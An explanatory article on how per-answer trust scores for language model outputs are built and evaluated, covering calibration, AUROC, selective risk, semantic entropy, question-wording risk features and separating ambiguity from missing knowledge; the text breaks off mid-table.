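# Real-time trust scores for language model answers: how they can be built and tested

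## What a trust score for a single answer is

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, choosing each from probabilities it learned from a very large body of writing. Its wrong answers tend to read as fluently as its right ones, so a reader who doesn't already know the facts can't easily tell them apart. A trust score is a number attached to one answer as it appears, before anyone has checked it, and is meant to indicate how likely the answer is to be correct. A reader may see the score beside the answer, or a program may use it to decide whether to show the answer, search for more material or pass the question to a human. If someone later judges the answer right or wrong, that judgment is called its error label. Testing whether trust scores are accurate requires error labels.

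A trust score applies to a single answer, whereas a benchmark score describes a model's average performance on a fixed set of test questions. An accuracy of 80% doesn't show which fifth of the answers were wrong. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with two systems. System A gets 66% of its questions right and system B only 50%. Each has an assessor, a separate program that predicts success on each question, and the mean squared error of those predictions is 0.132 for A and 0.029 for B. A user who can tolerate few errors is better off with B, despite its lower accuracy, because its assessor can identify the questions B will get right.

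### Where the signals come from

The inputs to a trust score come from the question, the model, the text the system retrieved, and the sources of that text.

Some features of a question can be measured without a language model. *Am I on the Right Track?* (2025) describes how search engineers use a query's length and the rarity of its words to estimate how well it will perform. A question that leaves out a date or a place poses a different risk, since it may have several reasonable answers.

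One can estimate a model's uncertainty about an answer by reading the probabilities it assigned to the answer's tokens, asking it the same question several times and comparing the replies, or asking it how confident it is. When a provider returns only text, token probabilities and the model's internal states are unavailable.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system uses the question to search a collection of documents and places the best-matching passages in the prompt. The model then answers from the question and passages together. Retrieval usually helps, but *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (Dado, Carmel and Kurland, 2026) found that it made the answer worse for more than 30% of the questions in one test set. A passage can also be on topic but useless. *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented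 Generation* (Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald, 2026) gives the example of a question about who won the most MVP awards in the NBA. The retrieved passage discussed the record holder but no longer contained the player's name, and the model, which had answered correctly without the passage, failed with it.

The last input is the reliability of the passage's source, an estimate of how often that publisher or document is accurate. Reliability is different from writing quality. When Tian and colleagues added measures of readability and general document quality to their other signals, their predictions improved only slightly.

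Working systems differ in which of these inputs they use. Cleanlab's system relies on self-checks and repeated sampling, while the Tampere Trust Index combines several kinds of signal into one number.

### Before and after the answer

| Origin of the signal | Available before the answer | Available only once the model has written something |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Length, rare words, missing details | None |
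| Model | Internal state after reading the question; probability of "yes" when asked whether it can answer | Token probabilities of the answer; agreement among sampled answers; a self-check of the answer |
| Retrieved text | Search scores; how well the passages fit the question | Whether the passages support the answer |
| Sources | Past accuracy of each publisher | Reliability of the particular sources that back the answer |

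Signals available before the model starts answering take little compute. In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) ask a model whether it can answer a question accurately and read the probability of "yes" from a single pass. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) train a linear classifier on the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes while processing the question, to predict whether the answer will be correct.

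A score computed before the model answers estimates a different quantity from one computed afterwards, a distinction Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) draw in *CALIBER*. The earlier score can only estimate the model's chance of solving the question, averaged over all the attempts it might make, while the later one can estimate whether a particular answer is correct. If a model tries the same question twice and succeeds once, both attempts deserve the same score beforehand and different scores afterwards. Finlay and colleagues trained models to give both scores. On questions unlike the training material, the smaller model's confidence shifted modestly in the right direction, rising by about 5 percentage points on average after a correct answer and falling by about 3.6 after a wrong one.

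Predictions of an answer's quality are more accurate when the system waits for the answer. Tian and colleagues measured how closely various predictions followed the actual quality of answers, using a rank correlation on which 0 means no relation and 1 means identical order. With their strongest search method, the best combination of early signals reached 0.31. The answer's perplexity, a measure of how improbable its words were under the model's own probabilities, reached 0.29 on its own, and early and late signals together reached 0.40. None of these correlations is strong, and to use the late signals, the system has to generate the full answer before it can decide anything.

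### Probability, ranking or support

A trust score of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 can mean three things, and the number alone doesn't show which. It may be a probability, in which case about 80% of the answers with that score should be correct. It may be a position in a ranking, in which case an answer at 0.8 is more likely to be correct than one at 0.6, but neither number corresponds to how often such answers are correct. Or it may measure groundedness, the degree to which the retrieved text supports the answer, whether or not that text is true.

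Systems often estimate groundedness with an entailment model, which classifies whether one text supports another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. The score is the probability the model assigns to the retrieved passages supporting the answer. A wrong answer therefore scores near 1 if it was copied faithfully from a mistaken web page, while a correct answer scores low if the language model produced it from its training and no passage supports it. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) follow earlier work in separating factuality errors, which conflict with the world, from faithfulness errors, which conflict with the supplied text. A groundedness score is meant to detect faithfulness errors, and it indicates factuality only to the extent that the documents are correct.

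### Calibration and discrimination

A trust score is calibrated if it matches how often answers are correct, so that about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are correct. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE), for which zero is a perfect result. ECE groups answers into bins by score and averages the gaps between each bin's average score and its share of correct answers, giving more weight to bins with more answers.

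Discrimination is how well the score ranks correct answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, and a scoring program gives every answer 0.8. There is one bin, its average score is 0.8 and its share of correct answers is 80%, so the ECE is zero. The score is perfectly calibrated. It is also useless for telling answers apart. There are 80 × 20 = 1,600 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, every pair is a tie, and a tie counts as one half, which makes the AUROC exactly 0.5. (The convention for ties matters here. The formula printed in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) counts only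 strict wins, and would give this score an AUROC of 0.)

Suppose another program gives 0.9 to each of the 80 correct answers and 0.7 to each of the 20 wrong ones. Its AUROC is 1, but its calibration is poor, with an ECE of 0.22, because the answers scored 0.7 are never right and those scored 0.9 always are. With enough error labels, this is easy to fix by fitting a curve that maps raw scores to observed frequencies. As long as the curve always rises, the order of the answers doesn't change. No such curve can improve the constant score's AUROC, because every answer has the same score.

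Near-constant scores occur in practice. One of the training methods that Finlay and colleagues compared had a low ECE of 0.023 on mathematics problems with their larger model, but an AUROC of only 0.508. Their own method had almost the same ECE, 0.022, with an AUROC of 0.797. Many papers also report the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong). It is 0.16 for the constant score above and 0.106 for the program that separates right from wrong. Because the Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination, it can improve when either of them does.

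A trust score with good overall AUROC and ECE can still mislead users. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports AUROCs from 0.80 to 0.96 in an audit of several decision models. Among 819 Portuguese answers with a confidence of 0.97 or more, one model made 6 errors, fewer than the roughly 25 that good calibration would allow. More worryingly, a model with an overall ECE of 0.045 in Portuguese had an ECE of 0.312 on requests about dates and times. Small groups inflate ECE somewhat, as the audit notes, but hardly by that much. Calibration is a property of a collection of answers, so a model's overall calibration may not hold for a user who asks only about dates.

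### Thresholds, coverage and selective risk

Most uses of a score end in a yes or a no. The threshold is the score below which the system flags an answer, withholds it or sends it to a person. Coverage is then the share of questions that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. In the example of 100 answers, the constant score of 0.8 offers only two outcomes. A threshold of 0.75 lets everything through, with coverage of 100% and selective risk of 20%, and a threshold of 0.85 blocks everything. The program that gave 0.9 and 0.7 does far better at 0.75, with coverage of 80% and no errors at all. Moving the threshold step by step and plotting the error rate at each level of coverage gives the risk-coverage curve, which shows what a user pays in unanswered questions for each reduction in errors. (Some of the literature also uses "coverage" for a statistical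 guarantee that a set of candidate answers contains the correct one, which is a separate idea.)

Terven and colleagues use a scoring rule that ties the threshold for answering to the penalty for a mistake. At a threshold of 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 points, a wrong one loses 0.85 and declining to answer earns nothing, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds 0.85. This method requires a calibrated probability. A score that only ranks answers can still work well in a system, but someone has to find the threshold by trying values on answers already labelled right or wrong.

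Terven and colleagues also show that a better score can improve both coverage and selective risk. They trained a separate selector to judge Qwen3-14B's answers. On trivia questions, the selector raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among the answers given from 23.0% to 14.5%, compared with a calibrated filter based on the model's self-assessment. The selector also beat the filter on a second set of questions, but under the scoring rule it still did worse than a system that never answers.

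The trade-off can also differ sharply between groups of users. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) tested gpt-6-luna on a task in 15 languages. When the test kept only the most confident half of the answers in each language, the error rate was 8% in English and 29% in Urdu.

### Unclear questions and missing knowledge

A low score may have different causes. DNV's *A Practical Guide to Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* gives the example of a user who asks for help with a pig that has got stuck in a pipe. Oil and gas companies use the word "pig" for a device that travels through pipelines to inspect them. A model may answer questions correctly about both these devices and farm animals, yet be unable to determine which one the user means. This uncertainty is aleatoric, which means it comes from the question or the evidence. Epistemic uncertainty comes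 from gaps in the model's knowledge, as when someone asks about emission standards that took effect after its training data ended.

More training or a document search can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but if a question is ambiguous, the model needs to ask the user to clarify it. The two kinds of uncertainty are hard to tell apart from the outside. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Origins of Stochasticity* that the boundary between them blurs in language models, because both act through the same token probabilities and carry over from one word to the next.

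### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy, a model signal that appears often in this field, measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. Comparing only the wording makes a model look less certain than it is, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with one meaning. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sample ten answers to one question and use an entailment model to group them, putting two answers together if each entails the other. They then compute the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of spread that is zero when all the answers fall into one group and grows as they divide into more groups.

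Suppose the question is in which country the film director Billy Wilder was born, and of ten sampled answers seven mean "Poland" and three mean "Austria". In the simplest version of the method, the share of answers in each group serves as its probability:

−(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3) ≈ 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy calculated with natural logarithms. An even split between two meanings would give 0.69 nats, and ten answers with ten different meanings would give 2.30. Some authors rescale the result to run from 0 to 1. *HalluScan* (2026) does this by dividing by the largest possible value, which here turns 0.61 into about 0.27. Neither 0.61 nor 0.27 is a probability of error. Either number can be used to rank questions by risk, but converting it to a probability requires answers labeled as correct or incorrect.

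Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and tasks and found an average AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy computed on the exact wording. They used 2023 models, and in a newer comparison by Ou and colleagues, two other measures of agreement between sampled answers did better overall. Semantic entropy can also group answers wrongly, as in one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, where it put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different groups and flagged a correct answer as doubtful.

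Semantic entropy also has two deeper limits. It is a property of the question and the model rather than of any one answer, so a user who sees "Austria" gets the same 0.61 as a user who sees "Poland". And a model that has learned a falsehood will repeat it ten times out of ten, so its entropy will be zero. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method targets arbitrary errors and does not help with consistent ones.

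They also do not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, which matters for the Wilder question. Wilder's birthplace, Sucha, was in the Austrian part of Austria-Hungary in 1906 and is in Poland today. The seven-to-three split has an entropy of 0.61 whether the model lacks the fact (epistemic uncertainty) or has it but alternates between the 1906 and present-day borders when answering (aleatoric uncertainty).

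## Predicting errors from the wording of the question

A system can compute a trust score from the question's wording alone before the model writes anything, whereas semantic entropy requires about ten answers to the same question. The system can then ask the user for a missing date, for example, instead of guessing it. This only helps if badly worded questions lead to more errors. Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Query?*, looked for that link in 369,837 questions from 13 datasets.

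### The 17-feature study

These are benchmark questions, not messages that people typed to a chatbot, although Watson and colleagues call them "real-world queries". They come in three formats. In extractive tasks the model gets a passage that should contain the answer, in multiple-choice tasks it gets a list of options, and in abstractive tasks it gets only the question.

The August 2024 version of GPT-4o read each question and marked 17 features as present or absent, using a short definition and five examples for each. For instance, a question lacks specificity if it leaves out a time, place or entity that would settle its meaning, as "Tell me about Tesla" does. Separate software measured each question's length and grammatical structure.

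The same model then reworded each question, and Watson and colleagues kept the first six paraphrases that were close enough in meaning to the original. The rewording was meant to stop GPT-4o from repeating an answer it had memorised along with the exact question. GPT-4o answered each paraphrase once. A question counts as safe if none of the six answers was wrong, borderline if one to three were wrong, and risky if four or more were wrong.

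An ordinal regression, a model for outcomes that have an order but no fixed spacing, links the features to these labels:

log [P(label above k) / P(label at or below k)] = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … − τₖ

Here k is either "safe" or "borderline", each x is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't, and τₖ is a fitted cut-off. The ratio in brackets is the odds of the worse outcome. Adding a feature multiplies those odds by e^β, which is the feature's odds ratio. An odds ratio above 1 means more risk.

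| Feature of the question | Odds ratio | Adjusted change in the chance of "risky" (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of specificity | 2.38 | +21.2 |
| Clause complexity | 1.76 | +10.3 |
| Negation | 1.36 | not estimated |
| Unneeded details | 1.28 | not estimated |
| Pronouns with nothing to refer to | 1.24 | +5.9 |
| Words with several meanings | 1.10 | +1.4 |
| Rare words | 1.10 | +1.5 |
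| Named entities | 1.01 | 0.0 |
| Specialist subject | 1.00 | +0.1 |
| Superlatives | 0.90 | −3.2 |
| Clear intention | 0.85 | not estimated |
| Answerability | 0.33 | not estimated |

Rare words, words with several meanings and specialist subjects trouble human readers but hardly mattered here, with odds ratios close to 1. (With this many questions, even an odds ratio of 1.045 is easily statistically significant, so significance does not show that a feature matters.) The result for words with several meanings may be partly due to how they were detected. One of the examples given to GPT-4o to show it what to look for was "What is the weather like in Java?", because Java is also a programming language. GPT-4o then found such words in 38% of the questions.

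### Turning the odds ratios into a score

A question with a 20% chance of being risky has odds of 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. If the question is unspecific, the odds rise to 0.25 × 2.38 = 0.595, a probability of about 37%. If it is also answerable, they fall to 0.595 × 0.331 = 0.197, a probability of about 16%.

The starting point in that example is unusual, since GPT-4o marked 93% of the questions as answerable. A more natural starting point is an answerable question with a 20% chance of being risky, or odds of 0.25. If the question is instead unspecific and has no verifiable answer, the odds become 0.25 × 2.38 / 0.331 = 1.80, a 64% chance of being risky.

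Neither number is a trust score yet. A question is "risky" if the model got at least four of its six paraphrases wrong, so a 16% chance of being risky doesn't mean an 84% chance of a correct answer. The question may be borderline, and the model gets up to half of the paraphrases of a borderline question wrong. Computing the score also requires a call to a language model to find the features.

### Weaknesses of the score

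Task format matters more than any feature in the table. Risky questions made up 8.0% of the extractive tasks, 23.1% of the multiple-choice tasks and 44.5% of the abstractive tasks. The odds of a question being risky were about nine times as high in abstractive tasks as in extractive ones. The odds ratios above come from a version of the regression that leaves out both dataset and format, so a feature that is common in abstractive tasks will look risky even if it has no effect of its own.

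The last column of the table shows Watson and colleagues' attempt to correct for this. They estimated how likely each question was to have a feature, given its other features, dataset and format, and reweighted the questions to make the groups with and without the feature comparable. After reweighting, lack of specificity still raised the chance of "risky" by 21 points, and clause complexity by 10. The appendix leaves unclear whether the outcome was the observed label or the regression's own prediction. If it was the prediction, these results are much weaker evidence. Watson and colleagues gave no estimate for answerability, the strongest feature, because too few of the unanswerable questions resembled the answerable ones. They therefore treat it only as a correlate of error.

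A trust score that uses question length has to account for the task, because a single coefficient for all tasks can mislead. In the regression across all tasks, longer questions are associated with lower risk (odds ratio 0.81), but risk rises sharply with length within the abstractive tasks and stays low and flat within the extractive ones. The likely explanation is that the token count includes any supplied passage, so many of the longest inputs contain the answer. A higher number of clauses is also associated with lower risk (0.77), even though GPT-4o's judgment that a question has complex clauses is associated with higher risk (1.76).

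A different problem is that the error label depends only on a language model's verdict. For each answer, Watson and colleagues add 0.6 times the verdict, 0.3 times a string-similarity measure and 0.1 times a word-overlap measure, and they call the answer a hallucination (a plausible but false answer) if the sum exceeds 0.5. The verdict contributes either 0.6 or nothing, and the two text measures together contribute at most 0.4, so they never change a label.

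The judge can only mark a reply "correct" or "incorrect". If GPT-4o responded to "Tell me about Tesla" by asking whether the user meant the company or the stock, the judge would presumably mark the reply incorrect. Some of the 2.38 for lack of specificity could therefore come from sensible clarifying questions.

The predicted probabilities were reasonably calibrated, with an ECE of 0.05 to 0.06. But they cover only one model, which is more than two years old, and only English questions.

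### Adding and removing information

Correlations can't show how many errors the vagueness itself causes, because vague questions may also be hard ones. One way to find out is to make the vague questions precise. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) did this with questions from four benchmarks, including the one in its title. That question doesn't specify which championship it means or what counts as rich. The benchmark's answer is Manchester City, but GPT-4o answered Leicester City.

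Their classifier marked between 16% and 53% of each benchmark's questions as underspecified. One language model then rewrote those questions, and a second answered them. Scores for overlap with the reference answer rose in seven of eight comparisons. For GPT-4o on one benchmark, the score rose from 37.0% to 57.3%. However, the rewriting model had access to the correct answers, so these gains are an upper limit on what rewriting could achieve for a real user. Detection was also unreliable, as the best of ten models correctly labelled 71% of questions in one test set and 77% in a smaller, expert-checked set.

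In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) instead removed information from the questions. They wrote two versions of each of 142 factual questions, one complete and one without the main person or thing it was about, and kept the same answer key for both. For instance, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Comparing the two versions of each question cancels out differences in difficulty between questions. They gave both versions to five open-weight models, which makes 710 prompts of each kind. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

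| Outcome | Complete question | Subject removed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 425 (59.9%) | 226 (31.8%) |
| Wrong answer | 273 (38.5%) | 245 (34.5%) |
| Asked back or declined | 12 (1.7%) | 239 (33.7%) |
| Selective risk | 39.1% | 52.0% |

When the subject was missing from the question, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time and guessed otherwise. These guesses were less accurate than their answers to the complete questions, so missing information does cause errors. In the 469 cases where a model answered both versions, it was right only on the complete question 97 times and right only on the shortened one 20 times.

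The size of the effect depends on the model. Selective risk rose from 41.7% to 60.0% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 40.7% to 43.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. A weight for vagueness fitted on one model would be badly wrong for the other.

The answers gave readers little warning of errors. Only 27 of the 471 answers to shortened questions stated which subject the model had assumed or noted that something was missing. Wrong answers contained hedges such as "I think" somewhat more often than correct ones, but hedging predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.56. A score computed from the question can therefore provide a warning that is missing from the answer's wording.

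The experiment is an imperfect model of everyday use because deleting the subject of a question is harsher than forgetting to give a year, although some of the shortened questions still narrowed the answer down. Fourteen of the 142 questions referred to answer options that the models weren't given. With those questions excluded, selective risk still rose from 34.1% to 48.8%.

### Which errors the score should predict

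The table contains an apparent contradiction. Removing the subject made the answers less reliable, yet a smaller share of prompts ended in a wrong answer, 34.5% instead of 38.5%. Both are true, because the share of prompts that end in a wrong answer is coverage multiplied by selective risk:

- Complete questions: 0.983 × 39.1% = 38.5%
- Subject removed: 0.663 × 52.0% = 34.5%

Selective risk went up, but coverage fell by more.

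When a developer trains a score on such data, the choice of outcome and of which prompts to count can reverse the direction of an effect. Suppose the developer fits a regression to these 1,420 prompts, with a missing subject as the only feature. If the outcome is "this prompt ended in a wrong answer", the odds ratio is 0.84, and the score will rate vague questions as slightly safer. If the developer counts only the prompts that received an answer, the odds ratio is 1.69. If the outcome is "the user did not get a correct answer", it is 3.19.

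A trust score shown beside an answer should estimate selective risk, the chance that an answer is wrong given that the model answered. The reader already has an answer, so prompts on which the model asked for clarification are irrelevant. A program that decides whether to request more detail before the model starts needs the chance that the user won't get a correct answer. The share of all prompts that end in a wrong answer helps estimate how many errors a service will produce in a day, but as a trust score it would make vague questions look safer when the model doesn't answer them. Nobody knows before the model replies whether it will answer, so a question-based score needs separate estimates of coverage (the chance that the model answers) and selective risk.

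When labels count requests for clarification as errors, the result shifts towards the third target. Sadi and colleagues nearly published such labels as their final result. Their two raters had agreed in marking many requests for clarification as wrong answers. A later check moved 247 replies out of the answered group, 238 of them replies to shortened questions. If all 238 had counted as errors, selective risk on the shortened questions would have been about 68% instead of 52%. The 17-feature study had no such check, and its labels don't record how often GPT-4o asked for clarification.

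### Prompts about mental health

An answer can also fail by leaving out something the user needs. Ni, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions*, generated 2,075 messages asking for help with mental health. Each combined a user background, a topic, a situation and an emotional tone. They gave the messages to Llama 3.3, and three annotators checked the responses for false clinical content and for missing content that the user needed, such as where to turn in a crisis. They found false content in 6.5% of the responses and omissions in 13.2%.

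False content and omissions occurred on different topics. Of the responses about crisis and suicidality, only 4.3% had false content, which was below the average, but 36.2% had omissions, the highest rate of any topic. A score trained only to predict false content would rate these prompts as safer than most, although failures on them could do the most harm.

To see which features of a prompt mattered, Ni and colleagues paired failed prompts with successful ones that matched on background, topic and tone. The failed prompts were longer and harder to read. Prompts that led to omissions averaged 21.6 words, compared with 12.9 for their matches, and contained more unclear pronouns. Longer prompts were also riskier in the abstractive tasks of the 17-feature study.

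The user's background had no detectable effect, but the test was weak. Most prompts mentioned no particular background detail. Caregivers, for example, appeared in only 2.7% of them, which would be about two of the 76 pairs used to study false content. The prompts were also synthetic, and all the responses came from one model.

### Hand-written rules

The cheapest option is to skip the language model and check the question with a few rules. Baidya (2026), in *PassiveQA*, uses five:

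- the question has four words or fewer
- it contains a pronoun with nothing to refer to
- it contains a vague quantity
- it names no person, place or organisation
- it makes a comparison but leaves out one side

The ambiguity score is the average of the five results, and the system asks for clarification if it exceeds 0.45. If each rule gives 0 or 1, at least three must apply. "Which is better?" exceeds the threshold because it is short, names nothing and doesn't say better than what. "Of which tribe was this chief?" reaches only 0.4, even if "this" counts as a pronoun, so the system would answer it. The rules check for missing words and can't detect a name that fits two things. A question about when the Giants last went to the playoffs therefore scores 0, although a football team and a baseball team share that name.

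Baidya tested the rules only as part of a larger gate that also looked at the retrieved text and used a language model to judge whether that text was sufficient. The test had 900 questions, divided equally between those the system should answer, those that needed clarification and those it should decline. The gate chose the right action for 38% of the questions, compared with 34% for a standard retrieval system and an expected 33% for random choice. It identified 40% of the questions that needed clarification.

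The reported hallucination rate fell from 42.7% to 33.8%, but coverage, the share of questions answered, also fell, from 67.3% to 54.0%. If the hallucination rate is a share of all questions, the error rate among answered questions barely changed, from about 63.4% to 62.6%. This is poor support for using the rules as a trust score, though they might still be useful for catching very short questions with very little computation.

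### Trained predictors

A classifier can learn from examples which questions are likely to get wrong answers, without anyone choosing the features. In *Is There No Such Thing As A Bad Question?*, Watson, Cho and Srishankar (2024) trained one called HalluciBot, using the same number of questions as the later 17-feature study but answers from the older GPT-3.5. It predicts whether at least one of six answers will be wrong, counting one answer to the original question and one to each of five rewordings.

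HalluciBot was right on 69.5% of test questions. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its warnings that are correct with the share of error-producing questions it catches, was 76.0%. That score is less impressive than it sounds because about 59% of the test questions produced an error, so a program that flagged every question would have an accuracy of 59% and an F1 of 74%. Part of HalluciBot's advantage also came from the task format, since adding a tag that identified the format raised test accuracy from 66.1% to 69.0%.

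A clearly worded question can still be too hard for the model. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) therefore have a language model rate each question's demands on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, knowledge of several fields and how unusual the question is. A predictor fitted for each model then uses these ratings to estimate the model's chance of success. On unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks, these predictions were better than those of classifiers that worked directly from the text. The ratings also show a developer why a question looks risky, which HalluciBot's single probability doesn't.

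A system that has access to the model's internal state does not need a description of the question. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained their linear classifier on trivia questions, but it also worked on other sets of factual questions and predicted success better than the model's own stated confidence. It did less well on questions requiring mathematical reasoning. Chen and colleagues used their score to decide when to retrieve documents and when to pass a question to a larger model, and found that a suitable threshold could save computation without making the answers worse.

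Waiting until the model has begun reasoning may help predict errors. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested this by reading a model's internal state 48 tokens into its reasoning, before the model had stated an answer. The internal state predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.758 on 412 answers, 45 of them wrong. Some of that accuracy could reflect how hard the questions were. On 599 new questions, token probabilities and features of the question reached an AUROC of 0.681 without the internal state. Adding the internal state raised this by 0.053, with an uncertainty interval from −0.006 to 0.109, so the true gain may be zero.

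## Separating an ambiguous question from a model that does not know

As the Billy Wilder question showed, semantic entropy can be the same whether a model's answers differ because the question has two readings or because the model lacks the fact. A system that can't tell these cases apart has no basis for choosing between asking the user what they mean and searching for the answer.

### What disagreement can and cannot show

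*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) proves that two common families of uncertainty measures are guaranteed to track epistemic uncertainty (the model's lack of knowledge) only when aleatoric uncertainty (ambiguity in the question) is zero. One family uses the spread of one model's answers, and the other uses disagreement among several models.

The proof compares two distributions over the possible answers. The model's own distribution, p, gives the probability of each answer it might produce. The true distribution, p*, puts all its weight on one answer if only one is right, and divides the weight if several are. Total uncertainty is then the sum of two parts:

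total uncertainty = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p)

H(p*), the entropy of the true distribution, is the aleatoric part. KL(p* ‖ p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the epistemic part. It measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one and is zero only when the two match.

If a question has exactly one right answer, the first part is zero and the second, epistemic uncertainty, is −ln p(right answer). If the model's answers split 70 to 30, the right answer has a probability of at most 0.7, so epistemic uncertainty is at least −ln 0.7, or 0.36 nats. For questions with one right answer, high entropy therefore always means high epistemic uncertainty.

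Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee, because a model can put nearly all its probability on a wrong answer. If it puts 95% on one answer and that answer is wrong, its epistemic uncertainty is at least −ln 0.05, about 3.0 nats. A model whose average epistemic uncertainty is low can't make many errors that large. If the average is 0.15 nats, and half of all questions get an answer this concentrated, at most 0.15 / (3.0 × 0.5) = 10% of those answers can be wrong.

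Both guarantees fail once several answers can be true. In the earlier 70–30 split, epistemic uncertainty is zero if the true distribution is also 70–30, but −ln 0.3, or 1.20 nats, if only the minority answer is true. The model's probabilities are identical in the two cases, so no formula that uses only those probabilities can separate them. Adding more models doesn't help either, because three models that each give a different answer disagree as much as possible, yet all three answers may be true.

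To test this on real questions, Tomov and colleagues estimated the true distribution of answers to each question by counting how often each answer appears with the question's keywords in Wikipedia. For a question asking for one princess in *Frozen*, they counted 188 cases for Elsa and 91 for Anna, or 67% and 33%. They did this for 468 questions from MAQA, a dataset of questions with several right answers, and 2,553 from AmbigQA, a dataset of questions with several readings. The table shows, across six models, the chance that each method puts two questions in the right order of epistemic uncertainty, where guessing would score 0.5.

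| Method | TriviaQA (one right answer) | AmbigQA | MAQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.57–0.67 | 0.52–0.59 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.58–0.60 | 0.50–0.51 |
| Small neural network reading the internal state | 0.69–0.80 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.56–0.64 |

The proof doesn't cover the last row, because a model's internal state may hold information that its answer probabilities lack. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (Bakman, Kang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same split and estimates the epistemic part from internal states when the model answers from a supplied text.

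These results are less damaging to trust scores than they look, because epistemic uncertainty in this sense differs from the chance of a wrong answer. A model that says "Elsa" 99% of the time and "Anna" otherwise is never wrong, but its epistemic uncertainty is 0.89 nats because its answers don't match the mix in Wikipedia. A model that gives each name half the time scores only 0.06. Tomov and colleagues also leave out ambiguity that a clarifying question could resolve, which is the kind a chatbot can do most about.

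### Measuring how well a score finds errors

Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) test the prediction of errors directly in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*. Their main metric is the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). To compute it, one rejects answers one at a time, starting with the most uncertain, and plots the accuracy of those that remain. PRR compares the area under this curve with the areas for random rejection and for perfect rejection, which removes every wrong answer first:

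PRR = (area for the score − area for random) / (area for perfect − area for random)

If the three areas are 0.85, 0.70 and 0.95, PRR is 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.6. A PRR of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value means rejecting answers by score tends to remove correct ones first. Like AUROC, PRR depends only on the ranking, so a high value doesn't show that the score is calibrated.

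The experiments use three datasets:

- **AmbigQA** contains questions that people really asked, with a separate answer for each reading. Asked for the most common rock in the Earth's crust, a model may answer "mafic rocks", which is right for the oceanic crust, or "granite", which is right for the continental crust.
- **TriviaQA** contains trivia questions, most of them meant to have one answer. A language model labelled which ones were underspecified.
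- **NCQA** contains yes/no questions on which the evidence may conflict, such as whether the Middle Ages were the Dark Ages. For the ambiguous ones, both "yes" and "no" count as correct.

Five open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered the questions, and an answer counted as correct if it matched any valid reading. Staliūnaitė and colleagues also sampled ten further answers to each question and computed six measures of uncertainty:

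- the probability of the most likely answer
- semantic entropy
- semantic energy, which uses the model's raw scores before it converts them to probabilities
- SAR, which gives more weight to the words that matter most to the meaning
- CoCoA, which multiplies the uncertainty of the main answer by how much the samples differ from it
- MI, which feeds earlier answers back to the model and measures how much they influence the next one

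The baseline is a small neural network that predicts errors from one or all of these measures. With semantic entropy and Qwen3-14B, its PRR on AmbigQA was 0.54 for clear questions and only 0.30 for ambiguous ones.

### Mixing two experts

To correct for this, the system first needs to estimate whether a question is ambiguous. For Llama-3.1-8B on AmbigQA, each of the six measures separated ambiguous questions from clear ones barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.54 or 0.55. The model's internal representations did better, at 0.71 for the last layer and 0.73 for a middle layer. The finished ambiguity classifier reached 0.69 to 0.73 on AmbigQA, depending on the model, about 0.62 on TriviaQA, and 0.61 to 0.65 on NCQA.

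The classifier's output, â, is the estimated probability that the question is ambiguous. It sets the mix between two small networks, called experts, one for clear questions (Eᵤ) and one for ambiguous questions (Eₐ):

ĉ = (1 − â) × Eᵤ + â × Eₐ

The result, ĉ, is the log-odds that the answer is correct, and 1 / (1 + e^−ĉ) converts it to a probability. The numbers below are invented but follow the pattern Staliūnaitė and colleagues found, in which error rates rise steeply with entropy on clear questions and vary much less on ambiguous ones.

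| | Sampled answers agree (entropy 0) | Sampled answers split (entropy 0.61) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert for clear questions | 2.0 (88%) | −1.0 (27%) |
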